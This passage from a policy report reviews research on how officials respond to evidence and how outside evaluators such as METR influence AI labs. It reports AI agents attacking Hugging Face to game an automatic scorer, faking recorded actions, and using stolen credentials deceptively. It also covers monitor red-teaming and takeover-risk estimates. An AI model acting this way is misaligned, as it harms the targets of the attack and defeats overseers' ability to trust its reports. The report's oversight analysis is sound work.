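In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how far a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial, described only by its location and number of participants. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could use them to bid for the result. They bid 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36, and 99% bid something. Most received the result regardless of their bid, so the experiment also covered officials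 who weren't keen to know it.

On average, officials gave about two thirds of the weight to their earlier belief and one third to the trial's result, but individual responses varied widely. About 28% of officials didn't change their estimate, 15% moved away from the trial's result and 13% overshot it. Rounding explains some of this, because officials could answer only in coarse steps. Even so, a briefing that changes leaders' views on average may have no effect on the leader who has to decide.

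The officials gave large trials more weight than small ones, but by less than statistical theory recommends. If only sample size mattered, a trial in Colombia with 1,420 participants should have counted about 11 times as much, relative to the officials' earlier beliefs, as one in Jamaica with 130, but it counted 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether officials trusted the large trial too little or the small one too much.

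The second experiment measured whether mayors acted on research findings. At a national convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite another 937. An instructor presented the results of earlier trials without jargon and handed out a short written brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

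Interviewers who didn't know which mayors were in which group telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. Because most of the invited mayors didn't attend, the average effect across everyone invited was about four points.

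The session also changed beliefs. Estimates of how well the letters work were about 20% closer to the research finding than in the control group. The same was true of tax officials who had not attended, so the mayors had evidently passed the information on.

In the Brazilian case, research changed both what leaders believed and what they did, but conditions were very favourable. The letters cost little, offend nobody and bring in money that mayors want. Some mayors may have acted only because they learned that such letters existed, and the researchers concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. A chief executive who delays a model gives up revenue and part of a lead, so the result is better evidence that leaders will listen to research than that they will make a sacrifice because of it.

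### Good news and wide margins of error

Senior leaders often have no time to read research, so they rely on briefings from their staff. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied the kind of people who write those briefings. They recruited 400 participants through workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers.

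Vivalt and Coville compared the participants with an ideal reasoner, who would combine old beliefs and new results by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + k · (result − old estimate), where k = a / (a + b).

Here a is the variance of the person's earlier belief, which measures how uncertain it was, and b is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official thinks a programme raises school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study then finds 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 4, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4.

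Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme. They then saw invented results, which the researchers had randomly made better or worse than each person expected, with narrow, wide or no margins of error. Finally, they stated their beliefs again.

People moved further towards a result when it was better than they had expected, with good news raising k by about 0.17. But in a stricter analysis, limited to people whose k lay between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of answers fell in that range, so many people were answering in a way that the rule can't describe. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the margins of error, but that result was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

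If both biases are real, they add up. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of one programme. The participant's final estimate of the programme's effect is about 9% higher than that of an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs, and the range in which the participant is 95% sure the true effect lies is 31% too narrow.

Unlike the other experiment, the Brazilian one found no overall bias toward good news, but its data don't rule one out. Hjort and colleagues estimated the extra weight on good news at 0.02, with a range of about −0.11 to 0.15 compatible with their data. Their large trials also tended to bring bad news, and officials gave large trials more weight, which could have hidden a preference for good news. When the researchers analysed large and small trials separately, the estimates rose to 0.12 and 0.10, though neither was distinguishable from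 zero. The two experiments' results therefore conflict less than their published conclusions do, and it is still unclear whether the bias exists.

If people respond more strongly to good news than to bad news, this would matter in a lab with a launch date. For managers who want to release a model, passing a safety test would raise their confidence more than an equally informative failure would lower it. Repeated testing would then make them more confident than the results justified.

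Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide a real sum of money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Participants who saw wide margins of error for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. Uncertainty had a clear effect on choices, although its effect on beliefs was hard to detect. Perhaps people can see that a margin of error is a reason to find out more, even when they don't know how far it should change their estimate.

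This is encouraging for anyone who wants leaders to respond to doubtful evidence with a short delay and more tests. But the participants could choose research without losing anything themselves, whereas a lab that waits for more tests loses time to its rivals.

How researchers express uncertainty may matter too. Participants reacted more appropriately to a sample size than to the equivalent margin of error, and they gave more attention to a result with extra detail about the spread of the data. Reactions to sample sizes were still imperfect, as the Brazilian officials showed.

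### Why cities dropped policies that worked

A leader can accept a finding and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply behavioural science. The trials tested low-cost messages, mostly letters and emails, that encouraged actions such as paying a traffic fine. In 21 trials the city revised a message it already sent, and in the other 52 the message was new.

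The cities adopted the tested message in only 27% of cases, even though it was unusually easy for them to act on the evidence. City staff had helped design each message, and legal and political objections had come up before the trial began. The evidence came from the city's own residents, and the Behavioural Insights Team presented it to the city's leaders in plain language.

| Trials | Share adopted |
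|---|---|
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% |
| The message was new | 12% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial was still there | 33% |
| That employee had left | 19% |
| Effect positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Effect positive but not significant | 25% |
| Effect negative | 25% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference, and even the gap between the largest and smallest effects could have been due to chance. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending a similar message. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, while the academics and specialists the researchers asked had predicted 11.

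DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has people and a routine for sending it, so adopting the finding only means changing the words. A new letter needs staff to keep sending it after the trial, and cities usually didn't find them. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason. Years later, city employees remembered the trial result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases the researchers could check. Employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful forms of help.

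Cities were not randomly assigned to have an existing letter, so better-organised departments might both send more letters and adopt more findings. But the gap was just as large between trials in the same city, and it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. Inertia is the most plausible explanation, though the study doesn't prove it.

A bad test result may be easiest to act on if it comes up at a review that the lab already holds before each release. During a training run there may be no such review, and someone has to decide on the spot whose job it is to stop the run. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert during a run, but its staff were unsure whether to stop it.

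### When the evidence contradicts a politician's views

The cities' messages were not controversial, but Baekgaard et al., in *Role of Evidence in Politics*, chose a subject on which Danish parties have long disagreed: the use of private companies to run public services. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did.

Some of the councillors saw a table of parent satisfaction at two schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but a hasty reader might choose the first because it had more satisfied parents. When the researchers called the schools A and B, roughly three quarters of the councillors correctly chose the second, and their political views made no difference.

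When the researchers labelled one school public and the other private, political views strongly affected how well councillors read the tables. An estimated 84 to 98% of councillors who strongly favoured the side that did better read them correctly, compared with only 38 to 61% of those most opposed to it. Guessing would have got half right. These ranges include a version about road maintenance, in which the result of one of the two comparisons could have been due to chance. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret information to support a conclusion one already prefers.

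More evidence didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures about public and private rehabilitation centres, and every row favoured the same provider. With one row, the share who read the table correctly was 28 percentage points higher among councillors who liked the conclusion than among those who didn't. With five rows, the gap was 50 points, because those who liked the conclusion got better at reading the table and the others hardly changed. The increase was statistically reliable only when the private provider did better, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that extra evidence did harm.

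The councillors knew that the figures were fictitious, had to give an answer, and risked nothing if they were wrong. A councillor with long experience of private schools might also have had good reasons to discount one invented table, although participants were told to judge by the table alone. Baekgaard et al. also tested 1,006 ordinary Danes and found effects of similar size, so political experience did not clearly reduce the effects.

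In experiments, having to explain themselves often helps members of the public reason better, but it may not help politicians. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2020) told some members of the public and some councillors that they would have to justify their evaluation of two providers of elderly care. Both groups put more effort into the task, but the public relied less on their earlier attitudes while the councillors relied on them more. Politicians who expect to defend a judgement may spend the extra effort finding arguments for a position that voters already know they hold.

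The two papers' results rest on fewer people than they appear to, because most of the participants were probably the same. Christensen and Moynihan's main test used 889 councillors from the same 2,445, in the same weeks of 2014. In earlier work, Christensen had found a different form of the bias, in which politicians can read every number correctly and still reach their preferred conclusion by changing how important they consider each one. Left-leaning politicians usually rated exam results as less important than pupils' wellbeing, but reversed this when they learned that public schools did better in exams.

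Hjort and colleagues found no such tendency among the Brazilian officials, who if anything gave slightly more weight to results that went against their earlier beliefs. The difference is probably due to the subject, since the Danish parties were fighting over privatisation but the parties in Brazil were not fighting over programmes for young children.

Which of these results applies to pacing depends on how partisan the subject becomes. The Trump administration has called pacing a hoax, and some of its officials distrusted Anthropic well before the June 2026 suspension, so a report on one of the company's models would have readers who already held strong views about the company. The finding about justification is also a problem for policies that rely on explanation. Anthropic must publish its reasons if it continues development while it considers the industry's models highly dangerous. Publishing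 them lets outsiders criticise the reasoning, but if executives behave like the Danish councillors, it may also make the executives hold more firmly to what they have already said in public.

### Making impact easier to see

Officials can also fail to respond to evidence because it is hard to use. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US officials to value government programmes that differed in how much they achieved. The experiment took place in 2021 with 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

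The researchers measured elasticity, which is the percentage by which an official's valuation rises when a programme's impact rises by 1%. Someone who valued programmes in proportion to their impact would have an elasticity of 1. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3.3% more.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. Together the aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to about 0.53. Members of the public started lower, at 0.21, and the side-by-side display added 0.25 and the single figure 0.17, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*. The article also reports that officials with more evaluation experience were no more sensitive to impact than other officials. People who used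 the aids were more certain of their answers.

A side-by-side comparison with other models would have helped officials judge the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. A single figure is riskier for AI models than for social programmes, because evaluators know how to estimate a programme's total impact, but nobody has a reliable formula that combines a model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards and its honesty in tests. A bad formula would leave officials worse off than no formula if it made them more certain.

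Vivalt and Coville review experiments in which group discussion and training in statistics also somewhat improved officials' use of evidence. These methods take time, so they would have to come before a crisis.

A newer experiment, *What policymakers want* (2026), separates features of evidence that usually occur together. Participants compare two programmes whose descriptions vary in cost, sample size and type of study, from a focus group to a randomised trial. They say which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot and which for full use. Asking about pilots and full use separately is useful because officials may reasonably want much less evidence for a pilot than for a national programme, just as a lab may want less before giving a model to a few testers than before selling it to everyone.

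*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley et al., 2021) tested another approach, which was to give lawmakers ongoing contact with researchers instead of a single document. The study arranged this contact for randomly chosen offices in the US Congress that dealt with child and family policy. Afterwards, these offices valued research more as a way of understanding issues than the control group did, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. This is a change in behaviour as well as in attitude, but a member of Congress can easily add research to a bill, and most bills never become law.

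### Simulated AI crises

Several groups have run games in which players make decisions about advanced AI. The game with the longest published record is *Intelligence Rising*, a workshop for present and future decision-makers in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the workshop's facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years.

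The facilitators report that races between teams were destabilising, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of governments. Teams could cooperate once they saw the danger, and they often negotiated international agreements, but had difficulty making them hold. Security against hacking was crucial because it affected whether a lead would last. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game abruptly. But the facilitators had their own views about the subject, and one memorable game may have influenced their recollections more than several dull ones.

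RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, has run a series of exercises called *Infinite Potential*. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, players act as the president's senior security advisers while AI agents carry out destructive cyberattacks and nobody is sure who, if anyone, controls them. The players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If China was behind the attack, the US would need to deter it, but if nobody controlled the agents, the US might need China's help. Players therefore most needed to know the source of the attack, which they could not have learned from testing the AI's capabilities.

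A real incident in 2026 supports this part of the scenario. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. If the damage had been worse, officials might have spent those days preparing a response to the wrong attacker.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran about 25 tabletop games while writing its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Players take roles such as the US president, the head of the leading lab, the Chinese leadership and the AI systems. The published scenario splits into two endings after researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs that the lab's newest AI is misaligned. In one, the people in charge carry on because China is close behind. In the other, they slow down and investigate. The group thus considered both decisions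 believable on the same evidence, but it wrote the endings itself, and they don't show how often players made each choice.

In all these games, the organisers decide much of the outcome by choosing how far apart the rivals start, whether an AI is secretly misaligned, and what a slowdown achieves. If the rules make racing end in disaster, a game that ends that way adds nothing to the evidence that racing is dangerous. Players also know that a crisis is coming, while a real official would receive the warning alongside dozens about other things that week. Players who give up a lead also don't lose money or face angry shareholders.

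Games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. If no player knows who can order a lab to disconnect its agents, or whom to call in Beijing, the plan probably has a real gap, and the organisers can see it without a control group. Organisers could also learn how evidence affects decisions by running the same game many times and giving randomly chosen groups different reports. But with only a few players in each game, they would need a great many games to detect an effect unless it was very large.

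### How far the results apply to a pause

The field experiments measured how officials responded to evidence about what a policy had already done. Leaders considering a pause usually have evidence about what a model might do, and the harm they fear may never have happened. The officials could also easily reverse their choices, as when a mayor stops sending reminder letters. A company that gives up its lead may not get it back.

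The experiments also lacked the pressure of 12 June 2026, when officials had less than a day to act and people were telephoning them about it. The Brazilian mayors had more than a year to act, and the aid officials typically spent about half an hour on the survey. The studies therefore do not show how large any effect would be in a crisis, and a figure such as 10 percentage points should not be applied to AI.

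Findings about how organisations work are more likely than numerical results to apply to decisions about AI. The inertia in American cities had ordinary causes, such as a lack of staff and of attention from leaders, which also occur in labs and ministries. Both councillors and citizens showed motivated reasoning, and Christensen and Moynihan cite research that found politicians in Belgium, Israel and Canada at least as prone as the public to several other errors of judgement.

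There is much less direct evidence about company executives. DellaVigna and colleagues list some studies of whether firms adopt the results of their own experiments, and describe the evidence as mixed and limited. Those firms were not deciding whether to stop building a product because it might be dangerous. No experiment appears to have included the chief executives or safety officers of frontier labs, and one would be hard to run. Few people hold these jobs, they would probably guess the experiment's purpose, and labs make real decisions about pacing too rarely to compare a treated group with an untreated one.

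Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between researchers and policymakers in how they distorted new results, even though the researchers knew the studies much better and were more cautious at the start. This gives some reason to doubt that lab executives would handle evidence better than a mayor would, although they understand their technology far better than a mayor understands research on tax letters.

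## How outside research has reached decision-makers

Without experiments on lab executives, individual cases are the main evidence of whether outside research influences them. Publication dates help show whether a report could have influenced a decision, but they don't settle the question, because researchers often share drafts and talk to a lab's staff before they publish.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

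On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published the questions that an independent investigation of such an incident should answer. The next day it agreed with OpenAI to carry one out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

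OpenAI agreed to a narrow outside investigation, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days working at the company between 29 July and 16 August. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they got 1,196, covering nearly every agent that had used the main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

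The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would help. Somebody deciding when to restart training would most want answers to those three questions.

The main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flags", pieces of data that serve as proof of a successful break-in. They still attacked because they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking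 anyone.

The investigators also found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were small, obvious tests, but labs rely on such records to find out what their agents have done.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could and admit that they probably missed other errors. Their account of the overall sequence of events is therefore more reliable than their counts of particular behaviours.

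*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development when METR and Redwood published their findings on the incident on 26 August. OpenAI's two-week pause had ended by 18 August, so the published report can't have caused it. Two days after publication, OpenAI restarted its largest training run and attributed the restart to new safety and security measures. METR and Redwood had shown the company two earlier versions of the report, which may have influenced those measures, but no public evidence shows that they did.

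Their work also reached Congress. On 30 September, Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, would address senators on 16 September alongside the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. Neither event had led to a law by early December.

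### Security tests, risk reports and the international report

Outside research has had a more visible effect on smaller decisions. METR says that in March, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood later did similar work at OpenAI, which says it fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. Engineers can usually fix flaws like these without asking the chief executive to delay a product.

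Reviews of risk reports deal with larger questions and have had less visible effect. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, and criticised its argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reached the same conclusion in an updated review, and the model stayed on sale.

METR had good access for its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model. It saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic was evidently still revising the text, though perhaps not because of METR's comments.

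Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but had not when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed two of the report's sections. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace in November, after the company had decided to delay its next model.

The International AI Safety Report had a more direct route to governments, because they commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. About 30 countries also nominated experts to advise its writers. But the report leaves policy choices to governments and has had no visible effect on a pacing decision. The reasons OpenAI, Anthropic and the Commerce Department gave in 2026 concerned particular models, incidents and security weaknesses, which a general survey of the science can't cover. The report may have influenced what officials consider a reasonable law,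 but that would be much harder to trace.

### Embedded evaluators

An outside reviewer normally sees what a lab chooses to send, while an embedded evaluator works inside the lab and can find things that nobody thought to send. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab accept embedded evaluators permanently. According to The Indian Express, they would check whether the lab followed its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

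Anthropic announced its first team of outside evaluators on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share details when the stakes justify it.

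METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the contents. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and in October only METR was in the highest. The biosecurity group SecureBio was in the lowest, where evaluators need approval to publish. Anthropic was still working out an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

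Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
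| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some information is off limits, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons section of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; can't freely publish what employees tell it |
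| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but says they deliver much less than Altman promised. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its promises under the White House Accord, which may be true, since the accord called for less than Altman had offered.

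Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous practices early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. Anthropic chose METR and doesn't have to act on what METR finds. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Publicity is the only pressure METR can apply, so the rules on redaction matter a great deal.

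Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and rotate them, and says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They probably can't audit everything, but they could check a few specific promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

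According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its work with labs, though the labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free. For the Hugging Face investigation, the free use was worth about $400,000. METR's money comes from donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few organisations could raise that much. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC article, Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says evaluators need "a viable business model". If labs paid evaluators directly, an evaluator that criticised a lab might lose its income. A common fund would reduce that problem if someone other than the lab chose the evaluator.

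An evaluator can also lose its independence without taking any money from a lab, if the lab offers its staff jobs or buys the organisation. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Labs may also negotiate hard over what evaluators can reveal. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

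Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

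### Two sets of options for the US government

Evaluators supply evidence, but leaders also need to know what they can do about it. In July, lab employees called for the ability to pace AI development, and two groups then tried to turn that request into policies.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made 23 recommendations, most addressed to a particular agency or to Congress. IFP wants laws that require companies to be open about automated AI research, a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and a fully verifiable data centre, where outsiders could confirm how the chips were being used. It also wants tighter export controls and joint US-Chinese guidelines on rapid gains in capability. It chose measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be slow or harmless.

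IFP would slow research only if a specified activity crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have reason to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. IFP doesn't set the threshold. It says measurements support the claim that AI is taking over more research, and cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less sure that automation will speed up progress, and says the arguments that automation would be dangerous are mostly qualitative.

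The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four rules that would slow development directly. It suggests that the government could begin with almost no preparation.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
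| Computing shares | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time before models are at their most dangerous |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Stay below a level of risk that outside assessors estimate | Estimates are subjective, and a hostile government could misuse them |

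The rule on computing shares would leave 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether it was really safety research. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its rivals. The nine-month rule resembles the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, but is at least three times as long.

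The authors prefer the risk limit if a competent government could run it, because a company could then go faster by making its work safer. Their example limit is a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran this risk for 17 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. After three years it would be about 66%. A monthly limit therefore protects people only if it falls over time or the dangerous period is short.

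These figures are much weaker evidence than the measurements IFP uses. The authors wrote their proposals in about a week and call them tentative. They estimated the effects with their own model of AI progress, using their best guesses. They also made up some figures as examples, including a 75% chance of a takeover at full speed and a 40% chance with the risk limit.

The two groups disagree most about how much to do before the evidence is stronger. IFP wants to build the means to slow down, but worries about creating a regulator that officials might misuse. The AI Futures Project considers a takeover likely enough to justify strict limits once AI can fully automate programming, and perhaps earlier. IFP also wants to lengthen the American lead over China first, while the AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would hold China back too, because Chinese companies would have weaker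 American models to copy or steal. Both would let companies keep earning money from existing models, which reduces the financial cost of a slowdown. Neither proposal has visibly affected a decision so far.

### What outside researchers can do

Outside researchers benefit from knowing decision-makers before a crisis. OpenAI and METR agreed on an investigation within a day partly because METR had a plan, and probably also because they had worked together before. In February and March, OpenAI was one of four companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

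Research is more useful when it fits a decision that somebody already has to make. American cities were far more likely to adopt a tested message if they already sent a similar one. Anthropic's leaders must assess risk reports every three to six months, so a researcher could aim to finish a study before the next assessment. METR's May review came about three months after the model's release. By then, acting on it would have meant withdrawing a product.

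Researchers should state their uncertainty in numbers, as METR did when estimating Anthropic's acceleration, so that a leader can compare the range with a threshold. Stating uncertainty needn't lead to inaction; when aid officials saw wide margins of error, they moved money towards further research.

OpenAI's confusion over the September alert showed that a result is easier to act on if people have agreed beforehand how to respond to it. Before testing a model, an evaluator could ask the lab to write down which result would lead to a delay, who would order the delay, and what would end it. If the lab refuses, the evaluator has reason to doubt that the test will affect the decision.

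Finally, a finding has to reach a specific person, as the early warnings about the message board at OpenAI showed. Most researchers can't call a cabinet member, as Amazon's chief executive did, but they can find out who holds the relevant job, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and ask that person to confirm that they received the report.

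### Credibility, access and secrecy

Opponents of a policy may stop trusting the findings of researchers who campaign for it. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning and might be the last one. She labelled this as her personal opinion and kept it out of the investigation's report, so readers can accept the findings without sharing her view. But keeping opinion out of a report may not be enough for officials who already distrust the source, as some did in the June dispute over Anthropic.

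Researchers who depend on labs for access are under pressure to soften their criticism. Wijk and colleagues say that they didn't want to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that US crash investigators have, required by law if companies refused. A legal right of access would let evaluators criticise a lab without worrying about whether it would invite them back.

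Secrecy makes it harder for others to check the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the basic terms of the agreement. METR partly addressed this by stating on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers still have to trust METR that this specific statement is true.

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret, and an evaluator that holds it becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that wants employee-level access to several labs will need security closer to the labs' own.
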